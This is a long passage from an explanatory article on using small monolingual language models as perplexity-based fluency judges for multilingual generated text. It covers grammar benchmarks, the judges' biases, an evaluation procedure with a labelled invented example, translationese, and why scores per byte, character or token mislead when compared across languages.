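| Language | Pairs | Goldfish 100 MB | Goldfish 1 GB | Multilingual average | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 813 | 62.7% | 93.2% | 94.6% | 97.8% |
| Dutch | 1,771 | 66.6% | 86.6% | 88.8% | 95.8% |
| English | 212 | 86.3% | 92.9% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| Icelandic | 47 | 76.6% | 91.5% | 77.7% | 93.6% |
| Slovak | 294 | 77.2% | 96.3% | 84.3% | 95.6% |
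| Finnish | 400 | 95.2% | 98.8% | 90.9% | 95.0% |

The amount of training text made a large difference in Turkish, where guessing would score 50%. Turkish expresses negation with a suffix inside the verb, and Güven and colleagues suspect that the tokenizer makes this suffix hard to recognise. In Finnish, by contrast, 100 MB of training text was enough to score higher than Gemma.

The benchmark also includes a 5-gram model, which predicts each token from the four before it and averaged 63.2%. On the pairs it got wrong, where short word sequences don't help, accuracy fell to 87.8% for the Goldfish models trained on 1 GB of text and 73.6% for those trained on 100 MB, while Gemma 3 27B still scored 96.1%. A small judge therefore depends more on local word patterns and is more likely to miss an error when the words involved are far apart.

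These results support using a 1 GB Goldfish model to judge basic grammar in the languages tested, but they are less informative about the languages where a judge is most needed. Of the 33 languages in BLiMPPI, all but one have a 1 GB Goldfish model, and none is African. MultiBLiMP covers more languages, but it tests only agreement and is strongly biased toward Indo-European languages.

They also don't show that a Goldfish model's scores for machine-written text match human ratings. FLORES consists of human translations, and the pairs are human sentences with one deliberate error. A generator can make many other mistakes, such as choosing an unnatural word or translating an English idiom literally. Even in English, perplexity under the far larger OLMo2-13B did not correlate with fluency in the conditioning study described earlier.

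### How the weaknesses would distort a judgement

**Reasoning.** Chang and colleagues tested the models on reading comprehension and on common-sense questions about everyday events and short stories. On the reading test, where guessing would score 25%, Goldfish averaged 28.2% over 121 languages and the multilingual models averaged 30.1% to 30.6%. The differences were larger on the other two tests, but no model did well on any of the three. In 82 of the reading test's languages, XGLM 7.5B predicted FLORES sentences less well than Goldfish, but it scored higher on reading comprehension in 56 of them. Predicting text in a language is therefore a different skill from understanding what the text says.

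A judge with this weakness can't reliably tell a sound argument from a contradictory one. If a man dies in a story and later cooks dinner, the sentence about him cooking may be as predictable as any other sentence about dinner. The judge may also give a familiar false statement a higher probability than an unfamiliar true one. When the team gave the 1 GB English model the opening "Goldfish are", its most probable continuation was "a species of fish that are found in the sea", which is good English but false, because goldfish live in fresh water.

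A 5 MB training set holds about a million tokens. A word that makes up one in every million tokens of the language has roughly a 37% chance of not appearing in the set, whereas a 1 GB set would contain it about 200 times. A judge trained on so little text therefore assigns very low probabilities to many correct but uncommon words. It would tend to give better scores to a generator that uses only common words than to one with a richer vocabulary.

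It may also give looping text a good score. From the same opening, the 5 MB English model continued with "a few years of the most of the most of the most". At each step it chose the token it gave the highest probability, so it would also score a generator well for repeating the phrase. Larger judges have this problem too, as earlier examples showed, but this model started looping within a single sentence.

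Some languages have larger monolingual models. OpenEuroLLM's *Release of 38 Monolingual 2.15B LLMs Trained on HPLT v2* (2025) offers models with 17 times as many parameters as the largest Goldfish models. Each was trained on 100 billion tokens, compared with about 2 billion for a 1 GB Goldfish model, counting all ten passes over its data. They might score text better in the official languages of the European Union and the few others they cover, but they don't cover most of the languages in the Goldfish suite.

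The training text for a language can cover a narrow range of subjects. Languages with little text online often have a translation of the Bible, which can make up a large part of the data. The team left out collections that had only the Bible for a language, but this doesn't limit the Bible's share of the remaining text. Before the team removed repeated passages, about 32% of the text for the smallest Tok Pisin model came from a collection of Bible translations and 48% from web text gathered for machine translation. Wikipedia articles from one of the sources made up less than 1%.

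Such a judge would probably find a paragraph in the style of a Gospel easier to predict than an equally good one about repairing a phone. If two generators wrote about different subjects, the comparison could reflect the subjects more than the writing. Even on the same subject, the judge might assign higher probability to the old-fashioned phrasing of a Bible translation than to modern speech. The suite's data also varies in how clean it is, and a judge trained on badly formatted web pages may assign high probability to text with the same faults.

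The Goldfish models are monolingual only to the extent that automatic language identification sorted their training data correctly. It makes mistakes, especially between similar languages, and web pages often contain some English. Scores from these models could therefore miss cases where a multilingual generator slips into the wrong language, a fault that evaluators particularly want to catch.

Suppose 1% of a Swahili judge's training text is English. In an idealised case, the judge assigns a switch to English a probability of 1%, which adds about 6.6 bits to the text's total, and then predicts the English as easily as it would have predicted the Swahili. Over a paragraph of 200 tokens, the switch raises the average by only 0.03 bits per token. A real judge would probably predict English less well after training on so little of it, so the penalty would be larger. But the penalty for a switch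 shrinks as the share of English in the training text grows.

Some of the mixing is deliberate. The suite has separate models for two varieties of Quechua, Ayacucho and Cusco, and a general Quechua model whose training text includes both. The general model has more training text: 139 MB, compared with 124 MB for Ayacucho and 9 MB for Cusco. But it may also give a good score to a paragraph that mixes the varieties in a way no speaker would. And because its training text contains far more Ayacucho than Cusco Quechua, it could give good Cusco Quechua a worse score.

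## Using a monolingual model to judge a multilingual model's text

A Goldfish model can score a Swahili paragraph, but the number means little on its own. A score of 1.45 bits per character might be normal for a newspaper report and high for a children's story. To interpret it, an evaluator needs the same model's scores for similar text written by people. There is no standard procedure for this, so the one below combines precautions from several studies, most of which used only some of them.

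### A procedure

1. Start from human texts and turn each one into a prompt, so that the systems write about the same subjects as the people did. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, gave each model the first sentence of a speech from the European Parliament and asked it to continue in the same style. The instructions should be in the language under test. Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, found that Llama, Qwen and Mistral models wrote more natural Chinese when the prompt was in Chinese than when it was in English.
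2. Check the language of every output, and count outputs in the wrong language separately instead of scoring them. When Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, trained a model to answer in Norwegian, its fluency score started at 87.5% and soon settled at around 93%. The early score was lower because the model was more likely to answer in English, not because its Norwegian was worse.
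3. Cut all texts to the same length. A new word raises perplexity most in a short text, where the judge has little context, as *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* points out. Keep the full texts too, because a model may start repeating itself only after the cut.
4. Score every system's texts and the human texts with the same judge, and divide by the number of characters.
5. Work out how much human text varies. Divide the human texts at random into groups as large as each system's sample, and calculate the average score of each group. Guo and colleagues did something similar with a measure of how much two collections differ in vocabulary. Two sets of human texts in Chinese differed by 25.9%, while six models differed from human text by 33.3% to 41.0%. Without the first figure, a reader might take all of the 33.3% as a sign of unnatural Chinese.
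6. Report how far each system is from the human range and in which direction. Next to that, report how often the system repeats itself within a text and across texts, and how varied its vocabulary is, with the same figures for the human texts.

### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator has 200 Swahili paragraphs written by people and 200 written by each of two systems, all cut to 600 characters. All the numbers in this example are invented. The last column is the share of five-word sequences that occur more than once in the same paragraph.

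| Source | Bits per character | Difference from human text | Repeated sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.30 | – | 1% |
| System A | 1.45 | +0.15 | 1% |
| System B | 0.90 | −0.40 | 30% |

If the scores of human paragraphs have a standard deviation of 0.20, the averages of groups of 200 will nearly all lie between about 1.27 and 1.33. Both systems' averages are well outside that range. Ranking by lowest score would put B first, ahead of the human writers.

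That ranking makes no sense if the aim is to write like a Swahili speaker. The average human paragraph has a total surprisal of 780 bits and B's has 540, so B's text is much more predictable than human text. About one human paragraph in forty would score as low as 0.90, so a single paragraph with that score wouldn't be suspicious, but 200 paragraphs with that average are very unlikely to come from ordinary writing.

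In this case, the last column points to the cause. If 35% of B's paragraphs had fallen into loops and averaged 0.20 bits while the rest averaged 1.28, the overall average would be 0.90. B would then often get stuck in loops but otherwise write well. If removing the loops left the average at 0.90, the evaluator should look for very simple sentences, the collapse towards a single text described earlier, or passages B had memorised from text also in the judge's training data.

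*MegaWika 2* (2025), which describes a collection of Wikipedia articles in many languages, compares the perplexity of translations by three systems. For two of them, perplexity was lower for languages with small Wikipedias, where one would expect worse translations. These low scores may be misleading, and the paper suggests that they may show the limits of perplexity as a measure.

System A scores closer to human text, but that doesn't prove it is better. It may make grammatical mistakes, or it may just use rarer words. A system could also match the human average of 1.30 if half of its paragraphs were loops at 0.90 and the other half were gibberish at 1.70. The evaluator should compare the spread of the scores as well as the averages, and read some of the paragraphs with the lowest and highest scores.

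### Correcting for rare words

SLOR, short for syntactic log-odds ratio, is a fluency score that removes some of the penalty for rare words. It compares the judge's surprisal for a text with the surprisal that the words would have if the only thing known about them were how common they are:

SLOR = (surprisal from word frequencies alone − surprisal under the judge) / number of tokens

A higher SLOR is better, because it means that the words are easier to predict with the judge than from their frequencies alone. For example, suppose that "The cat slept" has a surprisal of 30 bits from frequencies alone and 21 bits under the judge, and that "The lynx slept" has 36 and 27. If each word is one token, the average surprisal under the judge is 7 bits per token for the first sentence and 9 for the second. The SLOR is 3 for both, so the second sentence is not penalized for containing a rarer word.

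The same correction could help explain System A's score. Suppose word frequencies alone would give 2.10 bits per character for the human paragraphs, 2.26 for A's and 2.00 for B's. SLOR, calculated per character instead of per token, is then 0.80 for the human paragraphs, 0.81 for A's and 1.10 for B's. Nearly all of A's extra surprisal would then come from its use of rarer words rather than from how it combined them.

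B's SLOR is still far from the human figure, and it now looks even better to anyone who thinks that higher is always better. SLOR doesn't protect against repetition and can make the problem worse. If "lynx" appears ten times in a row, the judge soon gives the word a surprisal of almost 0 bits, while its surprisal based on frequency alone is still perhaps 18 bits each time. Repeating a rare word therefore gives a higher SLOR than repeating a common one.

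SLOR is most useful when texts contain many names or technical terms, or when one system has a larger vocabulary than another. It matters less for minimal pairs, because the two sentences share nearly all their words, so the correction mostly cancels out. The word frequencies should come from the judge's own training text or something close to it. If the judge was trained on only 5 MB, these counts are unreliable for most words. Even with good counts, a SLOR score doesn't show whether a sentence is grammatical. In the pooled grammar test described earlier, many incorrect sentences still scored better than correct ones after similar corrections.

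### Why the judge should be monolingual

A multilingual model is often more convenient than a monolingual one for scoring text, because one model covers every language in a study. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, had three models rewrite short texts in six languages, including Swahili, so that a classifier would label them differently. They measured fluency by perplexity under mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, because GPT-2 covers only English.

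A multilingual judge may give better scores to sentences built like English ones, and therefore to a generator that tends to write them. Papadimitriou, Lopez and Jurafsky (2022), in *Multilingual BERT has an accent*, found this bias in multilingual BERT, an older Google model trained on more English than any other language.

They looked for constructions where speakers have a choice and only one of the options resembles English. In Spanish, "volveré" and "yo volveré" both mean "I will return", but English always needs the pronoun. In Greek, the subject can come before or after the verb, while in English it almost always comes first. For each model, the researchers calculated a ratio:

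r = average probability of the sentences with the English-like form / average probability of the sentences with the other form

They then compared r for multilingual BERT with r for a monolingual model of the same type (BETO for Spanish and GreekBERT for Greek). A higher r for multilingual BERT means it leans further towards the English-like form than the monolingual model does. The sentences in the two groups are unrelated, so r isn't expected to be 1 for any model. If one group is harder to predict, that affects both models.

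The researchers took all the sentences from grammatically annotated collections of real text. They didn't convert sentences from one form to the other, because altered sentences often sound awkward for other reasons. They had 283 Spanish sentences with a pronoun and 2,656 without one, and 1,446 Greek sentences with the subject first and 425 with the verb first. To reduce noise, they scored only one word per sentence, which was the main verb in Spanish and whichever of the subject and verb came first in Greek. In both languages, r was significantly higher for multilingual BERT than for the monolingual model.

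The size of the difference is hard to interpret, partly because the researchers used the model's raw score for the word instead of its probability. They also assumed that the monolingual models match native usage. The difference may arise because multilingual BERT carries English patterns over into other languages, or because its Spanish and Greek training text includes many translations from English. BERT is much smaller than current models, so the preference may be stronger or weaker in them. Still, the result shows that a multilingual judge can be biased in the direction that matters here, and that a monolingual model can serve as a check on it.

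### Accuracy and naturalness in translation

A translation may sound less natural because it is more accurate. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". The natural English translation, "My teacher is nice", omits that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" includes this but sounds odd.

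They define a system as perfectly natural if no observer could reliably tell its output from text that people originally wrote in the target language. Naturalness is a property of all the system's output together, not of a single sentence. A system that ignored the source and printed random German news articles would be perfectly natural but useless for translation. Accuracy is the average score on any measure that compares the translation with the source or with a reference translation.

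A(N) is the best accuracy that any system can reach while being at least as natural as N. Raising N can't raise A(N), because fewer systems meet the requirement. The paper also proves that the curve of A(N) is concave when naturalness is measured by any of a broad class of distances from natural text. If a coin toss decides which of two systems translates each sentence, the mixture's accuracy is the average of the two systems' accuracies, and its distance from natural text is at most the average of their distances. The best possible accuracy must therefore lie on or above the straight line between any two points on the curve, so each equal step toward perfect naturalness lowers it by at least as much as the step before.

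There would be no tradeoff if the most accurate system also matched natural text exactly, but Flamich and colleagues argue that this is extremely unlikely in practice. Weak systems can still improve in both accuracy and naturalness, because they are far from the best achievable combinations of the two.

To test this, the researchers measured naturalness with Gemma 2 2B. They calculated the model's average surprisal per token on a system's German translations and on 20,000 entries from a collection of German news, then took the absolute difference between the two averages. This measure is close to step 6 of the procedure above, and it would count B's low score as unnatural. In their data, every system scored higher than the news text, so taking the absolute value had no effect.

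They then had Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,024 German translations of each English sentence in the test set from WMT24, the 2024 edition of an annual translation competition. They picked the best candidate for each sentence under many weightings of accuracy against predictability. The results formed a curve of the predicted shape. All the systems in the competition fell below the curve, and those that human raters liked best were closest to it.

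Gemini and Gemma come from the same developer, and Gemma isn't a monolingual German model, so the curve alone would be weak evidence. But human ratings showed the same pattern. Among the stronger systems, better accuracy tended to go with worse fluency, most clearly in translation from English to German and from Japanese to Chinese. A system from Unbabel scored highest on the automatic measures and had good human ratings for accuracy, but it was less fluent, and the raters preferred other systems overall.

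An evaluator who uses a monolingual judge on translations should therefore report a separate measure of accuracy. Without one, readers can't tell whether System A scored higher because its text is faulty or because it kept the details.

### Picking the most predictable answer

Perplexity under another model can also help choose among several answers by the same generator. Gupta and Srikumar (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling with Repeated Sampling Improves Multilingual Text Generation*, had six models write up to 100 answers to each prompt and kept the answer with the lowest perplexity. The prompts were open-ended and in nine languages, including Hindi, Telugu and Turkish. Gemini 2.0 Flash then compared the chosen answer with a single ordinary one.

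The chosen answers won more often than they lost for all six generators, and most of the gain came from the first 25 samples. On a second set of prompts, mainly about programming and mathematics, choosing by perplexity didn't reliably help and sometimes made the results worse. The gains on the first set fit the earlier finding that perplexity is more informative when the texts are otherwise alike, since the candidates were all answers by one model to one prompt and varied little in subject and general style.

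The scorers were Llama 3.1 8B and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Meta made one of the generators from that Llama model, so some of the tests came close to self-scoring. Perplexity also helped with the Qwen and Aya generators, which came from other developers, and this is better evidence that an outside model can judge text. However, neither scorer was monolingual. No person rated the answers; Gemini did, and it comes from the same developer as Gemma. The study shows that choosing by perplexity can find answers that a prompted model rates higher, but it is much weaker evidence that Hindi speakers would prefer them.

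### Traces of translation

Translationese, the traces that translation leaves in a text, is one of the main things a fluency judge should detect. A multilingual model may produce it even when it isn't asked to translate, either because it was trained on translated text or because it relies on English patterns internally.

In August 2026, Valentini and colleagues measured how often a classifier labels language models' text as translated. They trained the classifier for German, Spanish and Greek on European Parliament speeches, half of them original and half translated from English by people. Its features included the frequency of function words and sequences of parts of speech. It was right more than 99% of the time on new human texts. It labelled 60.2% of the German texts by Gemini 2.0 Flash as translations, and 37.6% of those by Llama 3.3 70B. For Spanish, the figures were 56.6% and 34.7%.

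Some of this may reflect the general style of language models, since the classifier for English also labelled some of their English texts as translations. On a cleaner version of the data, the share for German was still 18 to 26 percentage points higher than for English. The effect was smaller in Greek and Pashto, even though models have less training text in those languages, possibly because less of that text is translated from English. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

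Common words were often the best signs of whether a text was original or translated. In German, frequent use of "auch" ("also") was the strongest sign of an original text, while "äußerst" ("extremely") was a sign of translation. The models mostly avoided words like "äußerst", but their use of "auch" was closer to that of translators. Guo and colleagues found a similar effect in Chinese, which uses the passive much less than English. Among 40,000 three-word sequences, a pattern typical of the passive ("he was named") occurred 10 times in Chinese by native writers, 56 times in Chinese by Llama 3.1 and 175 times in English.

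People are not very good at noticing such habits. In a small test, a native speaker of German labelled none of the Gemini sentences as translated, while an annotator for Spanish labelled 28.6% of each model's sentences as translated. The annotators had co-written the paper and saw single sentences, while the classifier saw about 2,000 tokens at a time. A sentence without "auch" is good German, and the problem appears only when the word is too rare across hundreds of sentences. Guo and colleagues also tried to collect human ratings, but their annotators found it hard to judge naturalness from individual texts.

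A likelihood judge has the same difficulty, and its average score can even move in the wrong direction. Suppose "auch" makes up 1% of the words in original German, and a very simple judge gives it a probability of 1% at every position. Each use adds 6.6 bits to the total, while each word that is not "auch" adds only 0.014 bits for its absence. A system that uses "auch" half as often as people do therefore scores better by about 0.03 bits per word. A real judge uses context, but it also does not directly penalize leaving out an optional word.

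*EPIC-EuroParl-UdS* (Kunilovskaya and Pollkläsener, 2026) provides evidence of this problem. It is a collection of original, translated and interpreted speeches from the European Parliament. The researchers scored its English texts with the small version of GPT-2 and its German texts with a German model of the same type. The table gives the average surprisal in bits per word.

| Text | English | German |
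|---|---|---|
| Written, original | 6.05 | 6.22 |
| Written, translated | 5.95 | 5.99 |
| Spoken, original | 6.49 | 7.00 |
| Spoken, interpreted | 6.42 | 7.14 |

In both languages, the written translations were slightly more predictable than the originals, so a monolingual judge that treated lower scores as better would have ranked the translations higher. Extra training on original speeches barely reversed the order. Originals then scored 4.90 and translations 4.95 in English, compared with 5.19 and 5.20 in German. These professional translations may contain fewer traces of another language than machine-written text does. Translators also tend to simplify, which makes a text more predictable, while foreign constructions make it less predictable, and the two effects may cancel out.

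Wang and colleagues used a multilingual judge and got equally mixed results. They compared texts a model wrote directly in a language with texts it wrote in English and then translated. On one of their two data sets, Qwen2.5 7B's Swahili had a perplexity of 23 when written directly and 46 when translated. But Gemma 3 27B's translations had lower perplexity than its direct writing in both German (27 compared with 35) and Arabic (27 compared with 82).

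A single average is therefore a poor detector of translationese. A monolingual judge is probably more useful for specific comparisons. For example, an evaluator could take every sentence in the model's Spanish text that has an optional pronoun, remove the pronoun, and count how often the judge assigns the shorter version a higher probability. Shorter sentences tend to get higher probabilities, and some of the edited ones will sound awkward, so the evaluator would have to run the same test on human text and compare the results. Counting common words and constructions in the model's text and the human text is simpler and doesn't require a judge.

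### The missing test against native speakers

No published study seems to have scored multilingual generators with Goldfish models and then checked whether native speakers agree with the scores. So no part of the procedure seems to have been tested against native speakers' judgments, including the assumption that a score closer to the human average means better writing. Chang and colleagues recommend the models as baselines for writing basic grammatical text, not for evaluating other models.

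The closest substitute comes from Samuel and colleagues, who asked five native speakers of Norwegian to compare 300 pairs of answers by three models and say which was more fluent. They also built an automatic fluency scorer. Where the annotators reached a consensus, the scorer matched it in 85.5% of cases, compared with 83.2% for individual annotators.

The test was fairly easy, which makes this result less impressive than it sounds. Two thirds of the pairs included Mistral Nemo, a multilingual model whose Norwegian answers lost about nine times out of ten. In a third of the remaining comparisons, the annotators rated the two answers equally fluent. A scorer that always picked the other model over Mistral Nemo and guessed otherwise would have been right roughly 80% of the time.

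The researchers trained the scorer on pairs of better and worse texts, so it also isn't a likelihood judge. The pairs included language learners' sentences with their corrections, and Norwegian sentences with versions that the researchers had translated into English and back. This training teaches the scorer directly about grammar mistakes and translationese, which a Goldfish model learns about only indirectly. The scorer and all three generators descend from the same version of Mistral Nemo, so the scorer isn't independent of them either.

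A capable multilingual judge can do better than a very simple monolingual one. *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer* (2021) compared several automatic fluency scores with human ratings in more than one language. Scores from XLM-R, a multilingual model that predicts each word from the words on both sides of it, were the best and correlated strongly with the ratings in all the languages. In Italian, scores from KenLM, a simple type of model that looks at only a few words at a time, correlated weakly to moderately. Goldfish models predict text much better than KenLM models do, so the comparison doesn't show whether XLM-R would beat a Goldfish model.

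The missing study would not be hard to design. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a collection of machine-translated training data, used a suitable format to compare models trained on translated text with monolingual ones. Raters saw two continuations side by side, without knowing which model had written each, and chose the more fluent one or a tie. Researchers could score similar pairs with a Goldfish model and calculate how often its scores agree with the raters' choices. The pairs should include text by people, repetitive text and text from systems of similar quality, so that the judge can't do well just by identifying the worst model. Because people miss patterns that appear only across many texts, some raters should also compare groups of texts.

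### What the judge is neutral about

A Goldfish model shares no weights with the generator, so the generator doesn't get the direct advantage of scoring its own text. But the Goldfish model still assigns higher probability to text that resembles its own training data, whether or not that text is well written.

The parliamentary speeches show how large this effect can be. Both models were trained mainly on written text, and both gave speech a higher surprisal than writing. In German, the difference between original speech and original writing was 0.78 bits per word, more than three times the difference between written originals and translations. In English, the first difference was more than four times the second. A generator that writes natural dialogue could therefore score worse than one that writes stiff official prose, so the human texts have to be in the same register as the generated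 ones.

The same applies to dialects, as with the two varieties of Quechua mentioned earlier. An evaluator can measure this by scoring human texts from several regions. If the scores differ as much between regions as between systems, they can't be used to rank systems that write different varieties.

Loanwords cause a smaller version of this problem. Swahili speakers can call a computer "kompyuta", from English, or "tarakilishi", a word coined from Swahili roots. The judge will assign a higher probability to whichever is more common in similar contexts in its training text. A loanword that appears there often won't be penalised, but a recent one may get a very low probability. In the example, System A's paragraphs averaged 90 bits more than the human ones. If each unfamiliar word adds 20 bits more than a familiar alternative would, four or five legitimate new words per paragraph would account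 for the whole difference. SLOR would remove part of this penalty if the evaluator can estimate how common the new words are.

The generator and the judge were probably also trained on some of the same web pages. If the generator reproduces a passage that both have memorised, its score will be very low, as in System B's case. If the human texts were in the judge's training data, the human average will also be too low, and every system will look less natural than it is. Text that appeared after the judge was trained avoids this problem, but recent web pages may be machine-written, so it is safer to get new texts from known authors.

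Shared sources can also hide translationese. Wikipedia articles in smaller languages are often translated from English, a problem Valentini and colleagues warn about in their own Pashto data. A judge trained on such articles would score translationese as normal text, even though all its training text was in one language.

Code-switching, or mixing languages, is the hardest case. Many people do it when they write, but a monolingual judge will usually give the switch a low probability even if every bilingual reader would find it natural. The language check in step 2 may also reject such texts before the judge scores them. *IndicTalk* (2026), a collection of code-switched conversations, uses multilingual BERT as the judge. It scores only the versions in native scripts, because the versions in Latin letters have no standard spelling. Perplexities ranged from 9.14 to 18.52, which the paper takes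 as a sign of fluency. We can't tell whether those numbers are good without scores for conversations in which real speakers mix the same languages.

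## Why scores cannot be compared directly between languages

Suppose an evaluator follows the procedure from the previous section in two languages. A generator's Finnish scores 1.0 bit per byte under a Finnish judge, and its Hindi scores 0.56 under a Hindi judge. Even if lower is better, these scores don't show that the generator writes better Hindi, because they come from different texts and different judges, and a byte of Hindi holds less language than a byte of Finnish.

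### Where the difference could come from

The generator may really be worse at Finnish, which is what the evaluator wants to know. Four other causes could produce the same numbers.

Differences in the judges' training can affect the scores. Both languages have a Goldfish model trained on the equivalent of 1 GB of English text, but the Finnish training text may be messier or cover subjects further from what the generator wrote about. The tokenizer also affects any average per token, as the first section showed.

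The third is the script. Most Finnish letters take one byte, while each character in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, takes three. One written unit may also consist of a consonant and several attached signs, each stored as a separate character. In *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, a survey of why models do better in some languages than others, Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) add that spelling habits also matter. For example, people writing Arabic or Hebrew can include or leave out many vowel marks, so the same word appears in several forms.

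The last cause is that languages divide information into words differently. The Finnish word "talossani", for example, means "in my house", which takes three words in English. In *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) found that the average word in speeches from the European Parliament had 7.8 characters in Finnish and 5.5 in English. They also used the Goldfish tokenizers to count how many different tokens follow a given token within a word, which averaged 7.1 in Finnish and 2.1 in English. They suggest that having more possible continuations makes the next token harder to predict, although they didn't test this against actual perplexities.

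Researchers disagree about how much of the difference in scores between languages comes from the languages themselves. Shani and colleagues conclude that most of it comes from design choices, such as the tokenizer and the amount of training text, because the gaps often shrink when researchers control for those. This hardly matters to the evaluator, because the generator isn't responsible for a higher score whether it comes from the Finnish language or the Finnish tokenizer.

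### One sentence in five units

Part of the problem is the choice of unit. Suppose a translator puts a 50-character English sentence into Finnish and Hindi, and each translation has a total surprisal of 60 bits under the judge for its language. The Finnish version has 60 one-byte characters and 12 tokens. The Hindi version has 40 characters and 10 tokens, but takes 108 bytes, because six of its characters are one-byte spaces and the other 34 take three bytes each.

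| Unit | Calculation | Finnish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total bits for the parallel sentence | Sum of the surprisals | 60 | 60 |
| Bits per English character | Total ÷ characters in the English version | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Bits per character | Total ÷ characters | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Bits per byte | Total ÷ bytes | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| Perplexity per token | 2 to the power (total ÷ tokens) | 32 | 64 |

The totals are equal, but Finnish looks worse per byte, and Hindi looks worse per character and per token. The per-byte scores are the ones from the start of this section, so they could differ without any difference in the writing. The number of characters also depends on how the evaluator counts them. If the evaluator counted the written units a Hindi reader sees, there might be only 30, and the Hindi score per character would be 2.0.

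In their survey, Shani and colleagues recommend comparing languages with per-character or per-byte measures rather than perplexity. These measures remove the effect of the tokenizer, but the script still distorts them, as Shani and colleagues acknowledge.

Bits per English character avoids this problem by dividing every language's total bits by the same number, the character count of the English version. It requires an English version of every text. It ranks languages exactly as total bits do, and its only advantage over them is that it doesn't grow with the size of the test set. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) reports it alongside total bits, perplexity and bits per character.

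### Equal meaning, unequal information

Two sentences can mean the same thing and have very different probabilities. In the technical sense, the information in a sentence is its surprisal, which depends on the exact wording. *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations* (Poelman and de Lhoneux, 2026) therefore disputes the assumption behind comparing totals on parallel text, which is that sentences with the same meaning carry the same information, so any difference must come from the models.

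They illustrate this with invented perplexities. A Spanish model scores 20 on "Sabe jugar al ajedrez", while an English model scores 22 on "Do you know how to play chess" and 18 on "Can you play chess". Both English sentences are acceptable translations, so which model looks better depends on the translator's choice.

The split of a sentence's probability into message and wording, from the first section, helps to explain why. If a wording expresses only one message, then

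−log P(wording) = −log P(message) − log P(wording | message)

The second term is the number of bits needed to choose among the ways to say the same thing. Suppose one language has eight equally common ways to express a message and another has two. The choice of wording then adds 3 bits to the score in the first language and 1 bit in the second, even if both scoring models are perfect. The first term can also differ: a sentence about a council election in Tampere is less surprising in Finnish text than in Hindi text.

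Poelman and de Lhoneux tested how much this matters in practice. They trained small models on two collections of parallel text, European Parliament speeches in 21 languages and United Nations documents in six. For each collection, they trained one model per language and one multilingual model, then scored about 2,000 FLORES sentences in each language. They compared six measures: average surprisal per token, perplexity, bits per character, two ratios between a language's bits per character and English's, and mean reciprocal rank. Mean reciprocal rank ignores the size of the probabilities. The model gets 1 point if the correct token was its first guess, 1/2 if its second, 1/3 if its third, and so on.

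With the monolingual United Nations models, English, Arabic and Chinese had similar surprisal per token, but Chinese had far more bits per character than any other language. Based on one of the ratios, Chinese would be more than three times as hard to model as English, but the researchers present this as an example of a tempting conclusion, not as a finding. The multilingual model gave similar results.

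They call that ratio "bits per English character". Unlike the quantity in the table above, it divides the Chinese total by the number of Chinese characters before comparing it with English, so it still penalises a compact script. The same calculation would score the Hindi sentence in the table as 1.5 times as hard as the Finnish one.

Their second experiment used 1,997 English news sentences, each with four German versions: two separate translations and a heavy paraphrase of each. The English score fell between the lowest and highest German scores for 47% to 52% of the sentences, depending on the measure and the model. For those sentences, the choice of German version determines which language looks easier.

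If a sentence's English score and its four German scores were random draws from the same pool, the English score would fall between the lowest and highest German scores 60% of the time, because three of the five ranks are in the middle. Single sentences are too noisy to rank languages. Averages over the whole set were more stable. With the monolingual models, English averaged 6.91 nats per token and the four German versions averaged between 6.43 and 6.64, so every German version looked easier to predict than English.

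The researchers could reverse this result by re-sorting the German sentences. The lowest-scoring versions of each sentence averaged 5.89, and the highest-scoring versions averaged 7.23, which is worse than English. This is an extreme case, because an ordinary translator wouldn't pick the most predictable version of all 1,997 sentences. But the scores of the four original versions also differed by about 3%, so a gap of that size between two languages could come from the translators' style.

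### Which measures held up

None of the six measures was the plain total for the sentence. *Apples to Apples?*, published in August 2026, seven months after Poelman and de Lhoneux's paper, includes that total. The researchers used 50 small monolingual GPT-2-type models, covering ten languages with five vocabulary sizes each, from 8,192 to 81,920 tokens. All the models learned from translations of the same text, about 20 million words per language and mostly film and television subtitles, so differences in content can't explain differences between the languages' scores. The researchers could also see how changing only the vocabulary affected the scores.

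They argue that a fair measure shouldn't depend on the length of the text in tokens, characters or bytes. The table shows the correlation between each measure's scores on FLORES and length, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Measure | Length in | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity per token | Tokens | −0.93 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | Tokens | 0.89 |
| Bits per character | Characters | −0.81 |
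| Bits per byte | Bytes | −0.94 |
| Total for the sentence | Tokens | −0.19 |
| Total for the sentence | Characters | −0.38 |
| Total for the sentence | Bytes | 0.14 |

The first four measures were misleading in predictable ways. Chinese came last per character and per byte because Chinese text uses few characters and few bytes. Models with small vocabularies scored better on perplexity and mean reciprocal rank than models with large ones, almost regardless of language. Only the totals had no significant correlation with any kind of length.

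Some of this is arithmetic, because dividing by length favors longer texts. The evidence that totals are free of the problem is weaker than the evidence against the other measures. With ten languages, a correlation of −0.38 could easily be chance (p = 0.28), but it could also be a real effect that the study was too small to confirm. Rankings by total also varied more between test sets. The researchers see this as a strength, because the measure responds to what the texts contain, but it also means that a ranking from one set may not hold for another.

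Their most striking example is the original GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English. It barely knows Russian, yet its perplexity on FLORES was better for Russian (9.5) than for English (49.8). On minimal pairs, it preferred the correct sentence 97% of the time in English and 43% of the time in Russian, where guessing would give 50%. Its tokenizer breaks Russian into fragments of words and even letters, roughly 110 per sentence compared with 25 for English, and many of the fragments are easy to guess from the ones before, which lowers the perplexity. The total for a whole sentence reflects the model's weaker Russian, at about 143 bits for English and 359 for Russian.

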